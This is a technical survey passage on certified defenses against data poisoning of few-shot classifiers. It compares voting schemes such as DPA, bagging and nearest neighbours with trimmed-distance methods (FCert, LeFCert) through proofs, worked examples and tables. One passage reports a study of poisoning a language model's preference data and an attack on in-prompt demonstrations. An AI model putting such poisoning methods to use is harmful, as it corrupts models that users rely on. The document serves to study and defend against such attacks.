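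In few-shot tasks, random draws can also leave a voter with no example of the right class. Wang and colleagues gave each voter as many examples as there are classes. In a 5-way 10-shot task, each voter therefore draws $M = 5$ of the $N = 50$ examples, and a fraction $(4/5)^5 \approx 0.33$ of the voters have no dog example and cannot answer "dog". Even with perfect embeddings, $p_a$ is at most 0.67. If the remaining votes are spread evenly over the four rivals, the gap is 0.59. The formula requires a gap of 0.53 for $T = 3$ altered examples and 0.68 for $T = 4$, so bagging can certify at most three here. Allowing for sampling error with 1,000 voters at 99.9% confidence lowers this to two.

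Larger subsamples don't help. With $M = 20$, only about 1% of voters lack a dog example, but certifying $T = 2$ would need a gap above 1, which is impossible. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the random draws with hashing, which limits how many voters each example can influence. It also computes how many predictions one poisoned set can change at once.

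### Nearest neighbours

The $k$-nearest-neighbours rule is already a vote, since it returns the most common label among the $k$ support examples closest to the query. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) shows that altering one example changes at most one of the voters. For example, an attacker can move a distant cat example next to the query, pushing a dog example out of the $k$ nearest. "Dog" then loses one vote and "cat" gains one, as in DPA, so the certificate follows from the vote gap in the same way. With $k = 10$, nine dog neighbours and one cat neighbour give $T^* = 4$ or 3, depending on ties.

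Jia and colleagues say their nearest-neighbour certificate has an advantage over DPA because an altered example corrupts only one voter, compared with two in DPA. This difference exists when DPA assigns examples by hashing, but not when it assigns them to fixed slots. DPA also works with any head, while the nearest-neighbour certificate covers only the nearest-neighbour rule.

The table compares the methods on a 5-way 10-shot task under the group attack.

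| Method | Votes that one altered example can spoil | Guarantee | Largest possible $T^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, 10 parts, fixed slots | 1 of 10 | Certain | 5 (4 if the class can lose a tie) |
| DPA, 10 parts, hashing | 2 of 10 | Certain | 2 |
| Bagging, 1,000 voters with 5 examples each | About 10% | 99.9% confidence | 2 |
| Nearest neighbours, $k = 10$ | 1 of 10 | Certain | 5 (4 if the class can lose a tie) |

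A variant of the nearest-neighbour rule takes a vote among all examples within a fixed radius of the query. It allows a better bound when the attacker must use the same poisoned set for many queries. In a group of queries with different predicted labels, removing an altered example can take a vote for the predicted class from at most one query, because each example has only one label. Certifying queries jointly in this way improved certified accuracy by 15.1% on MNIST with 1,000 altered examples.

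### Heads fitted by training

Voting requires the user to replace one head with many. Some certificates instead cover a single head fitted to all the examples. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) provides one for a linear classifier on pre-trained features, against an attacker who changes only labels.

They fit the classifier by least squares, with labels 0 and 1, which makes its score for a query a weighted sum of the training labels, $\alpha^\top y$. The weights $\alpha$ depend on the embeddings and not on the labels. Now imagine flipping each label at random with probability $q$ before fitting, and let $p$ be the probability of the more common answer. The smoothed classifier returns that answer, and it stays the same under any $r$ label changes with

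$$r \;\le\; \frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}} .$$

Because the score is a sum, the Chernoff bound gives a lower bound on $p$ without any sampling, so the certificate holds with certainty. But at $q = 0.1$, the formula requires $p \ge 0.993$ to certify even one flip. An exact combinatorial calculation certifies about twice as many flips for the same $p$.

On a dog-versus-fish task with 1,800 training images, an attacker could change over 99% of an undefended classifier's answers by flipping at most 23 training labels per answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues certified that 81.3% of test images would still be classified correctly after up to 23 flips. Their setup assumes fewer features than examples, but a few-shot task may have 25 examples and hundreds of embedding coordinates. The user would have to compress the embeddings or rely on a regularization term, chosen without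 looking at the labels.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also suggest that their method covers clean-label attacks, arguing that changing an image to contradict its label is equivalent to changing the label. The formal guarantee doesn't cover clean-label attacks such as feature collision, because they change the embeddings and therefore the weights $\alpha$, which the proof holds fixed.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) covers altered inputs as well as labels, for any model trained by gradient descent. Its algorithm keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. At each training step, it bounds every example's gradient over all parameter values the attacker could have caused so far, adds the largest effect that $n$ altered examples could have, and widens the limits. After training, a prediction is certified if the lowest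 possible score of its class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. If the attacker may replace examples with anything, the user must also clip the gradients, because one example could otherwise move the parameters by any amount.

This method would apply to an ordinary linear probe without splitting the support set, but it is poorly suited to few-shot tasks. It assumes that every parameter can take its worst value at once, which no real attack can achieve, and Sosnin and colleagues report that it often needs large batches and few training steps to give useful bounds. In their medical imaging test, they fine-tuned the last layers of a network with batches of 6,000 images. A few-shot task has perhaps 25 examples, so each one can move the parameters 240 times as far in a single step. The bounds are also looser for several classes than for two.

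In a label-flipping test on MNIST, DPA did at least as well at every budget. It needed 3,000 models, which Sosnin and colleagues consider a drawback, but a few-shot ensemble has only about $K$ tiny classifiers. Voting is therefore the better choice unless the user has to certify an existing probe without changing it.

Later work extends both approaches. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) treats poisoning together with unlearning and differential privacy. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026) addresses backdoors with a family of distances between probability distributions, including the one that Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula is based on.

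### Examples in a prompt

A language model can classify from a few examples without fitting any parameters. The user puts the labelled examples and the query in the prompt, and the model generates a label. The examples in the prompt are the support set, and an attacker can alter them, as in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023). That paper also reviews findings that the choice and order of the examples can change a model's accuracy even without an attack.

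DPA's argument applies directly to examples given in prompts. The user divides the examples among separate prompts, runs the same model on each with the query attached, and takes a vote. In a 5-way 10-shot task with five examples in each of 10 prompts, a 9–1 vote would again certify four altered examples, or three if the answer loses ties. Even if text in an altered example determined the model's answer to that prompt, it would affect only one vote. The model must be fixed and always give the same answer to the same prompt, which rules out random sampling of the output. A search found no published certificate of this kind, so a user would have to rely on the general proof and measure the model's accuracy with so few examples per prompt.

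The closest published work splits training data rather than prompts. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) trains 20 language models on separate parts of a preference dataset, which records the answers people prefer, and takes a majority vote on each word fragment of the output. In one test with the small model OLMo-1B, an attacker with "Trump" as the target altered 10% of the whole dataset. The attack succeeded 35.7% of the time on a single model and 1.5% of the time on the ensemble. Altering 10% of the data almost certainly affects all 20 parts, so no vote-gap certificate would cover this attack. The low success rate on the ensemble suggests that the worst-case count of corrupted votes can greatly overstate the effect of real attacks.

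### Why good embeddings help

A vote can tolerate more poisoned examples when each voter needs fewer examples to be accurate. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) conjectures that if accurate prediction requires at least $n$ clean examples, no method can tolerate more than $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of size $N$, up to a constant factor. DPA comes within a constant factor of this limit because it can split the set into $N/n$ parts that each produce an accurate classifier, and their majority vote stays correct even if nearly half of them are poisoned.

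The upper limit is easiest to see in a memorization task, where a classifier can answer only for inputs it has already seen. If each input makes up one in $n$ of the examples, a set of size $N$ contains about $N/n$ copies of the query, and an attacker can control the answer by relabeling most of them. The conjecture has been proved for this task and one other special case, but not in general.

A good encoder lowers $n$. Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, show how much this helps. In one version, each voter was a network trained from scratch on its own part of the data. In the other, each voter was a linear classifier on shared features, which an encoder had learned from the images without their labels.

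| Parts | Labelled images per part | Voter accuracy, from scratch | Median certificate (insertions or deletions) | Voter accuracy, shared features | Median certificate (label flips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 9 | 89.1% | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 5 | 86.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | None | 75.8% | 392 |

When the voters did not share features, splitting the data into more parts made them so inaccurate that the certificates shrank. Shared features made 50 labels enough to train a fairly accurate voter, and the certificates then grew with the number of parts. The certificates with shared features are not directly comparable to those without, as they cover only label changes, because an altered image could have influenced the shared encoder. A frozen foundation model removes this restriction. Jia and colleagues saw a similar benefit with nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10,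 where CLIP features improved certified accuracy by 43.0% at 500 altered examples.

The conjecture concerns attacks on one query at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it overstates what an attacker can do when a single poisoned set has to cause errors in many predictions.

For a 5-way 10-shot task, with $N = 50$, the exact vote formula is more useful than a limit with an unknown constant. If the embeddings are good enough to classify from one example per class, the support set can be split into 10 parts, and a unanimous vote certifies robustness to four or five altered examples. If each voter needs two examples per class, there are five parts and the certificate falls to two. If each needs five, there are only two parts, and even a unanimous vote certifies at most one. Each part in this split needs at least one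 example per class, so once an encoder can classify from one, a better encoder can make the votes more nearly unanimous, but only more examples per class can add parts.

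## Certifying against poisoned examples with trimmed distances

Voting turns each part of the support set into a single vote, so the certificate can't use how close the query was to each example. FCert, the method of Wang and colleagues, scores each class by a trimmed mean of the query's distances to that class's examples, which is the average after discarding the largest and smallest values. An attacker can change a distance by any amount, but extreme values are discarded, so a few altered examples can change the score only by a limited amount.

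FCert is a classifier in its own right, so its certificate doesn't cover the prototype rule or a linear probe.

### The rule

For each class $c$, FCert measures the distance from the query's embedding to each of the $K$ support embeddings and sorts the results so that $d_1^c \le d_2^c \le \dots \le d_K^c$. It drops the $K'$ largest and the $K'$ smallest, averages the rest, and predicts the class with the smallest average:

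$$R^c = \frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} d_i^c, \qquad \hat y = \arg\min_c R^c .$$

The user picks $K'$ in advance, and it can be at most $(K-1)/2$, rounded down. Wang and colleagues use this maximum by default, which is 2 for five examples per class, 4 for ten and 7 for fifteen. The score is then the median distance, which for an even number of examples is the average of the middle two.

FCert trims both the smallest and largest distances for each class because an attacker can add outliers at either end. An attacker who wants the query classified as "cat" can plant a cat example very close to it, which adds an unusually small distance to the cat list. The attacker can also replace a dog example with one far from the query, which adds an unusually large distance to the dog list.

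The score differs from the prototype rule even without trimming, because FCert averages distances and the prototype rule averages embeddings. With squared Euclidean distance, the default, the two are related by

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|g(x)-g(x_i^c)\|_2^2 = \|g(x)-e_c\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|g(x_i^c)-e_c\|_2^2 .$$

The last term is the spread of the class around its prototype. Unlike the prototype rule, an untrimmed average of squared distances therefore penalises classes whose examples vary a lot.

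In the 2-way 3-shot example from the first section, the squared distances from the query are 2.05, 3.05 and 6.85 for the dogs and 3.65, 6.25 and 11.65 for the cats. With $K'=1$ the scores are the medians, 3.05 and 6.25, so the answer is "dog". The attack that caused the prototype rule to misclassify the query moved the first cat example to (0, 0), where its squared distance to the query is 0.25. The cat median drops to 3.65, and FCert still answers "dog". But it can't certify this query even at $T=1$, because an attacker could instead replace the nearest dog example with a picture far from the query, which would raise the dog median to 6.85 and change the answer to "cat".

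### How far an attacker can move a score

Suppose the attacker alters $T$ of a class's $K$ examples, and let $e_1 \le \dots \le e_K$ be the sorted distances afterwards. Of the $i+T$ smallest original distances, at least $i$ are unchanged. At least $i$ of the new distances are therefore no larger than $d_{i+T}$, which means $e_i \le d_{i+T}$. Counting from the other end gives $e_i \ge d_{i-T}$ in the same way. Each position in the sorted list can shift by at most $T$ places, and averaging over the positions that FCert keeps gives

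$$\underline{R}^c(T) = \frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} d_{i-T}^c, \qquad \overline{R}^c(T) = \frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} d_{i+T}^c .$$

The score after the attack lies between $\underline{R}^c(T)$ and $\overline{R}^c(T)$. Both formulas require $T \le K'$, since otherwise the shift would go past the end of the list.

Wang and colleagues reach the same bounds by an exchange argument. They start with any attack assumed to raise the score as far as possible and convert it, one example at a time, into an attack that raises the $T$ smallest distances to match the largest. No step lowers the score, so no attack can raise the score further than this one. For instance, with distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and $K'=1$, the score is 3. Altering one example can raise it to at most 4, by changing the 1 to 5 or more.

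With $K'=0$, the score is a plain mean, and altering one example can raise it without limit because the attacker can make a single distance arbitrarily large. If distances have a maximum, the mean has a finite upper bound, but usually a very loose one.

### The certificate for each attack

For the individual attack, in which the attacker may alter $T$ examples of every class, the prediction $\hat y$ is safe if its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of every rival:

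$$\overline{R}^{\hat y}(T) < \min_{c\ne\hat y}\underline{R}^{c}(T).$$

In the group attack, where $T$ is a total, the best attack divides its budget between the predicted class and one rival, because altering a third class doesn't help. The certificate has to hold for every rival and every division:

$$\overline{R}^{\hat y}(t) < \underline{R}^{c}(T-t) \quad \text{for every } c\ne\hat y \text{ and } t = 0, 1, \dots, T.$$

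Suppose a class has five examples, $K'=2$, and the sorted distances from the query are as follows.

| Class | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (predicted) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Cat (closest rival) | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The scores are the third distances, 0.25 for dog and 0.47 for cat. Each altered example can move the dog score one place to the right and the cat score one place to the left.

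| Examples altered in the class | Highest possible dog score | Lowest possible cat score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 3 | No limit | 0 |

For the individual attacker, both entries of a row apply. At $T=1$, 0.30 is below 0.44, so the prediction is safe. At $T=2$, 0.41 is above 0.38, so the prediction is no longer safe and $T^*=1$.

With $T=2$, the group attacker has to pick rows whose alterations add up to two. Using both on dogs gives a dog median of 0.41 against a cat median of 0.47, using one on each class gives 0.30 against 0.44, and using both on cats gives 0.25 against 0.38, so "dog" wins each time. With three alterations, the attacker can replace three cat examples with copies of the query, without relabeling anything. The cat median becomes 0 and "cat" wins, so $T^*=2$ for the group attack.

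With the same ten distances, one altered example can defeat a plain mean. The means are 0.276 for dog and 0.482 for cat. If the attacker replaces the nearest dog example with a picture at any distance above 1.23, the dog mean exceeds the cat mean. Lighter trimming also weakens the group certificate. With $K'=1$ and one alteration per class, the trimmed distance is at most 0.32 for dog and at least 0.43 for cat, so $T^*$ stays at 1 for the individual attack. The group certificate falls from 2 to 1 because the bounds cover at most $K'$ alterations per class.

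Wang and colleagues find $T^*$ for each query by binary search over the range from 0 to $K'$. This works because a larger $T$ can only raise the upper bound and lower the lower bound, so once the condition fails, it fails for every larger $T$. Three tests are enough with fifteen examples per class, and with five, trying $T=1$ and then $T=2$ is just as fast. A correct implementation of the group version needs the strict inequality from the theorem, because the printed pseudocode certifies exact ties.

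### Tightness

Wang and colleagues prove that FCert's certificate is tight. For any query with certified size $T^*$, some attack with $T^*+1$ alterations changes the answer or produces a tie.

The proof constructs an attack that reaches both bounds. The attacker raises the dog score to its upper bound by replacing dog examples with copies of the one farthest from the query, and lowers the cat score to its lower bound by replacing cat examples with copies of the one nearest the query. In the table above, replacing two examples in each class changes the dog distances to 0.25, 0.30, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.41 and the cat distances to 0.38, 0.38, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.47. The classifier then predicts "cat", because the cat score of 0.38 is lower than the dog score of 0.41.

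This attack uses only copies of pictures already in the support set, with their correct labels, so all of its embeddings come from real images. If the proof had relied on embeddings that no real image produces, the actual classifier might be safer than its certificate. A user would easily notice duplicates, but the attacker could choose different pictures at similar distances.

The proof is less complete when $T^*$ has reached $K'$, because the attack then needs $K'+1$ alterations, more than the bounds cover. If $K$ is odd and the user trims as much as possible, copies of the query give the rival a score of 0, as above. If $K$ is even, one clean distance remains among the middle two and the attack can fail. For this case, Lai and colleagues derive bounds that apply to distances with a known maximum, such as the cosine distance, which can't exceed 2. With ten examples per class and $K'=4$,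 five altered dog examples can raise the dog score to at least 1, because one of the two middle distances can be 2. "Dog" would then stay certified only if every rival's embeddings pointed, on average, away from the query's. The extra bounds gain nothing in practice, and every FCert score they report at $T=5$ is 0.

Tightness also concerns only FCert's own rule. Another way of combining the same distances may have a larger certificate for the same query.

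### Why half a class is the ceiling

Since $K'$ is less than $K/2$, FCert cannot certify against an attack on half or more of a class's examples. For the individual attack, no rule that uses only the examples and treats all classes alike can exceed this limit. Suppose there are ten dog pictures and ten cat pictures, and the attacker may alter five of each. The attacker replaces five dog pictures with copies of the five remaining cat pictures, and five cat pictures with copies of the five remaining dog pictures. Both classes now contain the same ten pictures, so such a rule cannot distinguish them.

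In the group attack, the attacker would need ten alterations to do this, so the ceiling of $K'$ comes from FCert's rule. The fixed-radius vote from the previous section could tolerate more alterations. If all five dogs are inside the radius and no cats are, each alteration changes the vote gap by only one, because every class must keep its five examples. The answer would therefore survive any four alterations. Jia and colleagues' certificate for this vote guarantees only two, because it also allows for an attacker who turns a nearby dog example into a nearby cat example in one step. However, the vote needs a single radius that suits every class and every query.

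A classifier may still predict correctly when the attack exceeds the certificate. Wang and colleagues ran an individual attack on a 15-way 15-shot bird task with $K'=5$, comparing FCert with a variant that weights each remaining distance by the similarity between the example and the query.

| Altered examples per class | FCert, accuracy under attack | Weighted variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 | 0.982 |
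| 2 | 0.974 | 0.970 |
| 4 | 0.940 | 0.935 |
| 6 | 0.536 | 0.407 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

At six altered examples per class the certificate no longer applies, but FCert still classified more than half of the queries correctly. At eight, the attacker controlled the majority of every class, and accuracy was zero. The weighting didn't help, and at six altered examples it lowered accuracy considerably, probably because a planted example close to the query gets a high weight if it survives the trimming.

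### The experiments

Wang and colleagues tested FCert on three image data sets. CUB200-2011 contains photographs of 200 bird species, CIFAR-FS contains small pictures of everyday objects and animals, and *tiered*ImageNet is a large subset of ImageNet. They drew support examples and queries from the test classes, which number 30, 20 and 160 respectively. The encoders were CLIP and DINOv2, and the tasks were 5-way 5-shot, 10-way 10-shot and 15-way 15-shot. For each combination they drew 20 batches, each with a new support set and one query per class, so each certified accuracy is computed from 100, 200 or 300 queries, depending on the task.

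They compared FCert with the three voting certificates from the previous section. DPA used $K$ parts, bagging used 1,000 voters with $C$ examples each, and nearest neighbours used $k=K$. They report that FCert had the highest certified accuracy under both attacks, with both encoders and on all three data sets. Without an attack, it was about as accurate as the prototype rule and the linear probe. They plot the certified accuracies without listing the values, so the size of FCert's advantage is hard to compare with results in other papers.

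On the newsgroup posts, a collection of about 18,000 messages on 20 topics, Wang and colleagues again found that FCert outperformed the other certificates under both attacks. They used two commercial services as encoders, Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's embedding interface. FCert works with services that don't reveal their parameters because it needs only the encoder's embeddings.

They also varied FCert's two settings, $K'$ and the distance metric, in the 5-way 5-shot task. A larger $K'$ increased certified accuracy and hardly affected accuracy without an attack. The choice of distance made little difference, partly because FCert compares medians when there are five examples and $K'=2$. The median depends only on the order of the distances, and squaring them preserves that order, so Euclidean and squared Euclidean distance give exactly the same predictions and the same $T^*$. With ten examples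 per class, FCert averages two distances, and the choice could matter more.

FCert costs almost nothing to run. Wang and colleagues measured these times in milliseconds on the bird data with CLIP.

| Method | Building the classifier | Classifying one query |
|---|---|---|
| FCert | 7.63 | 0.36 |
| Prototype rule | 8.66 | 0.34 |
| Nearest neighbours | 8.89 | 0.39 |
| DPA | 10.13 | 0.41 |
| Linear probe | 112.30 | 0.52 |
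| Bagging | 283.52 | 13.92 |

The four fastest methods differ too little in running time to influence a choice. Lai and colleagues timed ten batches from start to finish on CIFAR-FS and measured 1.88 seconds for FCert, 2.04 for nearest neighbours and 3.30 for DPA. On *tiered*ImageNet, nearest neighbours took 5.24 seconds and FCert took 5.33.

### Is FCert better than voting?

In all of Wang and colleagues' main image tasks, the number of classes equals the number of examples per class. Under the individual attack, altering one example per class can then spoil every voter in nearest neighbours and, as the previous section explained, every part in DPA. In the 5-way 5-shot task, bagging would need two probabilities to differ by 1.34, which is impossible. With their general certificates, these three methods score zero at $T=1$ however good the encoder is. FCert can certify up to 2, 4 or 7 altered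 examples per class, depending on the task.

FCert deserves credit for this result, which comes from scoring each class separately. But the experiment therefore does little to test Wang and colleagues' own explanation, that FCert makes better use of a foundation model's high-quality embeddings, because that explanation would apply equally to the group attack.

Their version of DPA may also have been weaker than necessary. They describe each part as containing one example per class "on average", which suggests that they split the examples randomly or by hash instead of putting exactly one example of each class in every part. In a 5-way 5-shot task, about a third of the parts would then contain no example of the correct class and could not vote for it.

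Lai and colleagues retested FCert, DPA and nearest neighbours while evaluating their own method, so they had no obvious reason to favour any of the three. They used CLIP on 5-way 10-shot tasks and counted $T$ as a total, as in the group attack. Each entry below gives the accuracy without an attack, then the certified accuracies at $T=1$ and $T=3$.

| Data set | FCert | DPA | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
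| CIFAR-FS | 0.88 / 0.84 / 0.72 | 0.88 / 0.86 / 0.60 | 0.80 / 0.76 / 0.48 |
| *tiered*ImageNet | 0.92 / 0.88 / 0.70 | 0.88 / 0.82 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.76 / 0.56 |
| CUB200-2011 | 0.96 / 0.88 / 0.66 | 0.94 / 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 0.78 / 0.46 |

Each figure is computed from 50 queries, so a difference of 0.02 is a single query. At $T=1$, DPA is ahead on two data sets and FCert on the third, and both certify 130 of the 150 queries overall. At $T=3$, FCert certifies 104 and DPA 96. Most of that difference comes from CIFAR-FS, and the two methods are equal on the bird data. Nearest neighbours is clearly behind, with 115 at $T=1$ and 75 at $T=3$. All three methods score zero at $T=5$.

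Lai and colleagues also classified scientific papers in two citation networks, using embeddings from GraphCLIP, a counterpart of CLIP for graphs and text. On the Cora network, FCert led DPA by 0.31 to 0.26 at $T=3$, although DPA was more accurate without an attack (0.75 against 0.71). On CiteSeer, DPA led without an attack (0.65 against 0.53) and at $T=1$ and $T=2$, and FCert led only from $T=3$, by 0.19 to 0.16. FCert tends to do better than DPA at larger budgets, but it is sometimes less accurate on clean data. This may be because the trimmed score keeps only the middle two of ten distances, while DPA counts a vote from every part.

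Neither method is better for every query. In the worked example with five dogs and five cats, FCert certifies two altered examples under the group attack. DPA with one dog and one cat per part also certifies two if every part votes "dog", but only one if the farthest dog (0.41) shares a part with the nearest cat (0.38), which makes the vote 4–1. A vote among the five nearest neighbours, four dogs and one cat, also certifies only one.

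DPA can certify more altered examples than FCert when the two classes' distances overlap. Suppose the dog distances are 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, and each cat is 0.05 farther away than the dog in the same part. All five parts vote "dog", so DPA certifies the prediction against two altered examples. FCert can't certify it against even one, because altering one dog example can raise the dog score from 0.40 to 0.50, above the cat score of 0.45. But DPA's result depends on how the examples happen to be paired. If each cat moved to the next part, and the last cat to the first part, "cat" would win the vote 4–1. FCert gives the same answer for any order of the examples.

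Against the individual attack, FCert's lead is large even outside the tasks that Wang and colleagues chose. A group certificate at size $2T$ also covers $T$ altered examples in every class, so certified accuracy under the group attack gives a lower bound for the individual attack. Lai and colleagues ran a further test with one 5-way 10-shot support set and 100 queries per class. With two altered examples in total, FCert's certified accuracy was 0.72 on CIFAR-FS and 0.76 on *tiered*ImageNet, so it would be at least that high with one altered example in every class. With four in total, the figures were 0.37 and 0.49, which are lower bounds for two altered examples in every class.

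DPA's general certificate requires a unanimous vote for a class that wins every tie. Only one of the five classes wins every tie, so DPA's certified accuracy can't exceed 0.20 with one alteration per class and is zero with two.

The choice between FCert and DPA depends mostly on whether an attacker can alter examples in every class. A user who downloads every class from the open web has good reason to prefer FCert. A user who worries about a few poisoned examples in total could use either, and might pick the one that is more accurate on clean validation data. The reviewers who accepted the FCert paper were concerned that poisoning of few-shot support sets "may not be pervasive or realistic on broad settings". Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker may have no access when the examples are few and come from a trusted source. Poisoning every class requires even more access.

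Neither paper tested FCert against stronger voting methods, such as those in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* and *Run-Off Election*. *Run-Off Election* adds a second round between the two classes with the most votes. Suppose ten parts cast five votes for "dog", three for "cat" and two for "bird". In the second round, each of the two "bird" parts votes for whichever of "dog" and "cat" it scores higher. If both vote for "dog", the margin grows from two votes to four. This could help in few-shot tasks with many classes, where votes for less popular classes are otherwise wasted, but the certificate must also cover attacks that change which classes reach the second round.

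Wang and colleagues released code that runs FCert with CLIP on the three image data sets under either attack. Its instructions don't cover any of the voting methods, so anyone who wants to make this comparison will have to write part of the code.

More recent work improves voting certificates by analysing the voters. EnsembleCert, described in a workshop paper listed by the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026), matches or beats certificates that treat every voter as a black box. On CIFAR-10 it certified up to 26.5% more label flips in the median with a hundredth as many parts. It covers only changed labels, so it can't replace FCert against altered pictures. But needing fewer parts would be especially useful in a few-shot task, where a class with ten examples can fill at most ten parts.

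## Using class names to strengthen the certificate

FCert computes its scores only from the support examples, which the attacker may alter. CLIP also embeds the class names, and an attacker who can change only the support set cannot alter those embeddings. LeFCert, the method of Lai and colleagues, adds the class-name embeddings to FCert's score. Radford and colleagues had already suggested using CLIP's zero-shot classifier as a prior for the weights of a few-shot classifier, and LeFCert is a version of this idea with a robustness proof.

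### The score

Let $p_1^c \le \dots \le p_K^c$ be the sorted distances from the query to the examples of class $c$, as in FCert. Let $q_1^c \le \dots \le q_K^c$ be the sorted distances from those examples to the embedded class name $t_c$, and let $u^c$ be the distance from the query to $t_c$. LeFCert drops the $K'$ largest and the $K'$ smallest values from both lists, computes

$$R^c = \sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} p_i^c \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{K-2K'}\left(\sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} q_i^c\right) u^c ,$$

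and predicts the class with the smallest score. By default it uses the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings and ranges from 0 to 2.

The first sum is FCert's score up to a constant factor, so setting $\lambda = 0$ gives FCert. The second term is the distance that a zero-shot classifier would use, multiplied by a weight that depends on the support examples. Lai and colleagues set $\lambda = 25$ for all three image data sets and found that the results weren't sensitive to it. Using a fixed value matters for the proof, because tuning $\lambda$ on the support set would let the attacker influence it.

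Lai and colleagues wanted the class name to count for more when a class's examples lie close to it. Their first version of the score uses similarities and does this. The final version uses distances instead, so the name gets more weight when the examples lie far from it. The certificate is still valid, because it covers the rule as written, but the rule penalises any class whose examples match their name poorly. Suppose there are five examples per class and $K'=2$. The dog examples are unusual, with a median distance of 0.80 to "dog", while the cat examples have a median distance of 0.68 to "cat". A query has a median distance of 0.40 to the dog examples and 0.45 to the cat examples, and lies 0.70 from "dog" and 0.80 from "cat". Its dog score is 14.40 and its cat score is 14.05. The lower score wins, so LeFCert predicts "cat", although the query is closer to both the dog examples and the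 name "dog".

### The bounds

Altering $T$ examples of a class can shift each sorted list by at most $T$ places, as the previous section showed for FCert. The attacker can't change $u^c$. For $T \le K'$, the highest possible score is therefore

$$\overline{R}^c(T) = \sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} p_{i+T}^c + \frac{\lambda}{K-2K'}\left(\sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} q_{i+T}^c\right) u^c ,$$

and the lowest, $\underline{R}^c(T)$, has $i-T$ in place of $i+T$. LeFCert certifies a prediction under the group attack if the predicted class's highest score stays below every rival's lowest score, for every way of dividing the $T$ alterations between the two classes.

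Theorem 1 in the paper contains a misprint. It lists the distances in descending order, but its formulas are correct only for ascending order, which Lemma 4 uses. With dog distances of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 and $K'=2$, the printed version would give 0.30 as the highest median after one alteration, below the unattacked value of 0.40. A program that followed the printed version would certify predictions that an attacker can change. The experiments probably used ascending order, because the reported certified accuracy falls as $T$ grows, which would not happen with descending order.

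The proof bounds the two sums separately, but the same altered examples have to change both, and the examples that most affect the first sum may not be the ones that most affect the second. The bounds are therefore valid but may be loose. Lai and colleagues don't prove that they are tight, whereas Wang and colleagues proved tightness for FCert.

### A query that FCert can't certify

The previous section described a query with those five dog distances, and with five cat distances that are each 0.05 larger. FCert can't certify it against even one altered example. Now suppose the query is at distance 0.70 from "dog" and 0.80 from "cat", and each class's examples are at distances 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 and 0.74 from their class name. Distances of this size between a picture and its caption are ordinary for CLIP. With $\lambda = 25$, the dog score is $0.40 + 25 \times 0.72 \times 0.70 = 13.00$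 and the cat score is $0.45 + 25 \times 0.72 \times 0.80 = 14.85$.

| Altered dogs | Altered cats | Highest dog score | Lowest cat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 13.55 | 14.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 13.28 | 14.55 |
| 0 | 2 | 13.00 | 14.25 |

"Dog" wins in every row, so the query has a certificate at $T=2$. The prediction would also hold under two alterations in each class, since 13.55 is below 14.25. The class names contribute 1.80 of the original gap of 1.85.

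An attacker can still defeat the classifier by altering three cat samples, but must move their embeddings onto the class name "cat". The median of the $q$ distances is then zero, the class-name term disappears, and the cat score drops to 0.80. Copies of the query fail because, although they reduce the median cat distance to zero, they lie 0.80 from "cat", which raises the weight and takes the cat score up to 16.00.

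### Beyond the trimming limit

The maximum cosine distance of 2 gives bounds beyond the trimming limit, as it did for FCert. For $K' < T \le K-K'-1$,

$$\overline{R}^c(T) = \sum_{i=K'+1+T}^{K} p_i^c + 2(T-K') + \frac{\lambda}{K-2K'}\left(\sum_{i=K'+1+T}^{K} q_i^c + 2(T-K')\right)u^c .$$

The lower bound keeps only the $K-K'-T$ smallest original distances in each list and sets the rest to zero.

The extension helps as little here as it did for FCert. With ten examples per class and $K'=4$, five altered dog examples could put a distance of 2 into the average that sets the weight, nearly doubling it. With distances like those in the example above, the prediction "dog" would stay certified only if the query were about 1.4 away from "cat", rather than the 0.80 assumed there.

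The previous section showed that no rule that uses only the examples and treats all classes alike can withstand an attacker who alters half of every class. Class names remove this limit because they still distinguish the classes when the pictures don't. LeFCert reintroduces the limit by computing the weight of the names from the examples. If the user fixed the weight in advance at 18, the names would contribute 12.60 to the dog score and 14.40 to the cat score whatever the attacker did. The median picture distance always stays between 0 and 2, and the query in the example would have a certificate for any five alterations instead of two. Lai and colleagues vary $\lambda$ but not the form of the weight, so the effect of a fixed weight on accuracy is unknown.

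### One poisoned set for all queries

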